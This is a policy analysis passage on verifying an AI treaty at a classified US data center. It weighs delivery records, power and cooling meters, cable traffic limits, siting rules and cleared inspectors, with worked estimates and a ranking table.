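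Purchase and shipping records could help inspectors check a state's claims without entering its facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how such records undermined Syria's account of its nuclear work. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, to shield hospital radiation rooms. But the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA thought was very likely a secret reactor.

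The delivery records for Hall D may be classified. A supplier's invoice for all the chips sent to the campus is an ordinary business record, but subtracting the commercial halls' counts from it would reveal Hall D's total, so an agency could classify the invoice and those counts in combination. A log showing which customer received each server would be even more sensitive.

Inspectors at the loading dock would not be subject to the rules for entering a SCIF, and counting chips is not an export. But the company's contracts would still have to allow the disclosure, and the company would have to keep encryption devices out of the inspectors' sight. A permanent inspection booth on its land might also be a taking that requires compensation.

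### Power, cooling and the outside cable

Electricity readings from a meter on Hall D's supply line give a rough upper limit on the number of chips. The upper limit on computing capacity is less certain because newer chips do more work per kilowatt.

Cooling readings would help to catch a second power source, such as a generator inside the hall. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, which the cooling system must carry away. If water cools the hall and warms by 10°C on its way through, the flow needed to carry away Hall D's full load of 5.6 megawatts is:

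5,600 kilowatts ÷ (4.2 kilojoules per liter per degree × 10 degrees) ≈ 133 liters a second

If the meter showed 5.6 megawatts but the water was carrying away 8, inspectors would know that the meter was missing something.

A yearly energy total can sometimes rule out a large training run. On the assumptions already used for Hall D, a run of 10²⁵ operations needs:

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours

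6.9 million × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 9.7 million kilowatt-hours

The 800 chips in the back room would use about 9.8 million kilowatt-hours in a year at full power. A yearly total below 9.7 million would show that the room's chips had not completed such a run by themselves that year, unless they were more efficient than assumed. The test is less useful for the other 3,200 chips, which would use 39 million kilowatt-hours at full power and would have to stand idle about three-quarters of the time to stay below 9.7 million.

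If a hall is busy, inspectors would have to work out what the chips were doing, which is difficult from power readings alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using sensors to estimate how much computing a data center has done. The operator would then have to declare jobs that account for that total, and secure computers would rerun some of those jobs to check them. In Hall D the jobs are secret, so inspectors would have the total but could not check the operator's account of it.

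The readings may themselves be classified. Hourly readings could reveal a surge of work before a military operation, and officials could classify even a yearly total if it helped outsiders estimate how much computing an agency does. Sending the readings to Beijing might also violate the 2026 ban on Chinese access to the Defense Department's clouds. A yearly total measured outside the hall would be the easiest to release.

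Chips that report their own location would not help in Hall D, because they need a live connection to outside servers, which the hall's sealed network blocks.

Inspectors could, however, measure how much data passes through the hall's outside cable. This would help them detect a training run spread across several halls, because the chips would have to keep exchanging results. In the MIRI report's example, a group of 128 chips training Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, would need to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. To answer questions in text, the same group would need to receive only about 85 kilobytes a second, or 1.5 million times less.

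The report proposes limiting connections between groups of chips inside a data center, but a treaty could similarly limit traffic through the wall. Hall D has enough chips for about 31 such groups, so a limit of 2.7 megabytes a second would be enough for text. A meter could measure this traffic without decrypting it.

A data limit would not stop a training run that used only Hall D's own chips, and it would be too tight for customers who send satellite images or video. A finished model the size of Llama, about 812 gigabytes, could still leave the hall in three and a half days. The report treats its figures as illustrative and warns that developers might compress the data or use hidden radio links.

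### Keeping classified work elsewhere

A treaty could instead keep classified work out of the data centers that inspectors visit. The MIRI report proposes keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military sites and allowing no other computing in the same building as AI chips. The second rule protects power readings, which would be useless if other power-hungry machines shared the meter. The report rates both rules as highly feasible within one to two years.

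On the example campus, the company would move Hall D's customers to another site with its own power supply. Inspectors could then examine Halls A, B and C, the substation and the cooling plant without learning anything about military work. The agencies could arrange the move through their contracts without disclosing secrets to foreigners.

But the classified chips would still exist, and inspectors would know no more about them, so the treaty would still need to cap uninspected chips at about 790 nationwide. The Defense Department might accept that cap if it could train models on unclassified data in inspected halls and use its classified chips only to run them. After the agreements of May 2026, though, it would probably consider a few hundred chips far too few even for running models.

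### Cleared Americans who report yes or no

The United States could also send in its own citizens. Inspectors with the right clearances and approvals could open every rack in Hall D and read the logs, then tell the inspectorate only whether the hall complied. Each agency would have to agree that the inspectors needed the information, but the rules on foreign visits and deemed exports and the ban on Chinese access would not apply.

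Their answer could still disclose a secret. A "yes" that confirmed a classified chip count would need official approval. A "no" would reveal that the United States was breaking the treaty, and the agency involved might try to keep that answer secret on military grounds. The implementing act should therefore let these inspectors send either answer directly to the inspectorate and protect them from prosecution for doing so.

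Another state would have little reason to believe a "yes". Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Hall D is hiding a forbidden run. It expects American inspectors to say "yes" whenever the hall complies, and also 90 percent of the time when it does not, out of loyalty or fear. After hearing "yes", China should still put the chance of cheating at:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47 percent

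If it expected a false "yes" only 10 percent of the time, the figure would fall to about 9 percent. The value of the answer depends almost entirely on the inspectors' independence, and the US government would control their clearances. In the 1988 *Egan* case, the Supreme Court held that an employment appeals board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. An inspector who lost a clearance after an unwelcome report might therefore have little recourse.

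The missile treaty avoided this problem by requiring inspectors to be citizens of the inspecting country. An AI treaty could at least let the inspectorate choose the Americans from a long list, pick the racks at random, watch the team enter and leave, and question its members afterward about their methods.

Both sides might trust a computer program's findings more than a person's. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that they can examine a program in full before it sees any secrets, which they cannot do with a human inspector. The MIRI report describes a program that would check a model's inputs and outputs and report only "permitted" or "not permitted". But Harack warns that current hardware for keeping data secret during processing might not withstand an attack by the United States or China. Someone would also have to investigate each "not permitted" result, which could expose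 secret work to foreigners.

### Could the White House accord's auditors do it?

The United States will soon have a group of outside AI auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed in September 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

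These auditors would be a poor substitute for treaty inspectors. Their job is to examine safety controls, and none of the announced commitments mentions counting chips or looking for secret training runs. They would also need clearances to enter Hall D. The accord does not cover some of the companies most likely to own such a hall. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign. Only four of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements signed the accord.

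China would have further reasons for doubt. The companies hire their own auditors, and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the accord. The director of national intelligence, who also oversees the secrecy of the classified area, chairs the government task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies.

Private inspectors can still be credible if the inspecting side hires them. Up to 23 of the 30 American inspectors at Votkinsk worked for Hughes Technical Services, a contractor the US government had hired to check on the Soviet Union. For Hall D, an international inspectorate could hire cleared American auditors from a list approved by both countries. Paying them through the inspectorate would make them less dependent on the company, though Washington could still withdraw their clearances.

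### Combining weak evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence. Three use hardware: security features in chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. But they expect that states could evade the hardware layers until engineers solve many remaining problems. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

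Few of these layers would be available at Hall D if the host refused entry. Network taps would have to go inside, and only some sensors could stay outside. An American technician who told inspectors about the hall could go to prison unless the implementing act created a lawful channel. The MIRI report suggests asylum for whistleblowers, but the United States would be very unlikely to let someone who knew its intelligence secrets move to China. Other states could use spies and satellites without permission, though they might struggle to prove their findings to anyone else.

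Combining weak checks can still help. If dock inspections, cooling readings and foreign intelligence each had a 40 percent chance of exposing a hidden group of servers, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 percent

That assumes the checks fail independently. If the company supplied both the delivery log and the cooling readings, the same few employees could falsify both.

On secrecy, Baker and colleagues mainly want to protect models, data and code from theft. A system could do that and still reveal the size of Hall D or when it was busy. Baker's earlier study gives some reason to think governments might accept such disclosures. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other how many treaty-limited nuclear weapons they had and where they kept them, which was at least as sensitive as a chip count.

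Baker also found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The American mission at Votkinsk, for example, continued under the later START treaty, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Inspectors might similarly start at Hall D's loading dock and get inside years later.

The table ranks the options from least to most intrusive. The confidence ratings are rough judgments about what a skeptical foreign government would believe.

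| Evidence | Intrusion | Confidence it gives | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and foreign intelligence | None that the host agrees to | Low | None for the host |
| Siting rules | Very low | High for inspected halls, none for classified ones | Contract changes |
| Yearly energy and cooling totals | Low | Medium for a small room, low for a busy hall | Possible classification, and limits on sending data to China |
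| Meter on the outside cable | Low | Medium that the hall is not part of a larger run | Possible classification of traffic levels |
| Inspectors at the loading dock | Medium | High for changes in the chip count, none for how the chips are used | Contract terms and classified delivery records |
| Frequent power readings | Medium to high | Low to medium for how the chips are used | Probable classification, and limits on sending data to China |
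| Cleared Americans inside | High, but few secrets leave | High for Washington, low for Beijing | Agency approval for access and for the answer |

Dock inspections and cooling readings are the best pair of methods, because anyone who smuggled in enough chips to matter would also have to cool them. Neither method would show whether the 4,000 declared chips were training a forbidden model. To settle that from outside, the Defense Department could keep the hall's total energy use below 9.7 million kilowatt-hours a year, about a fifth of what it would use at full power.
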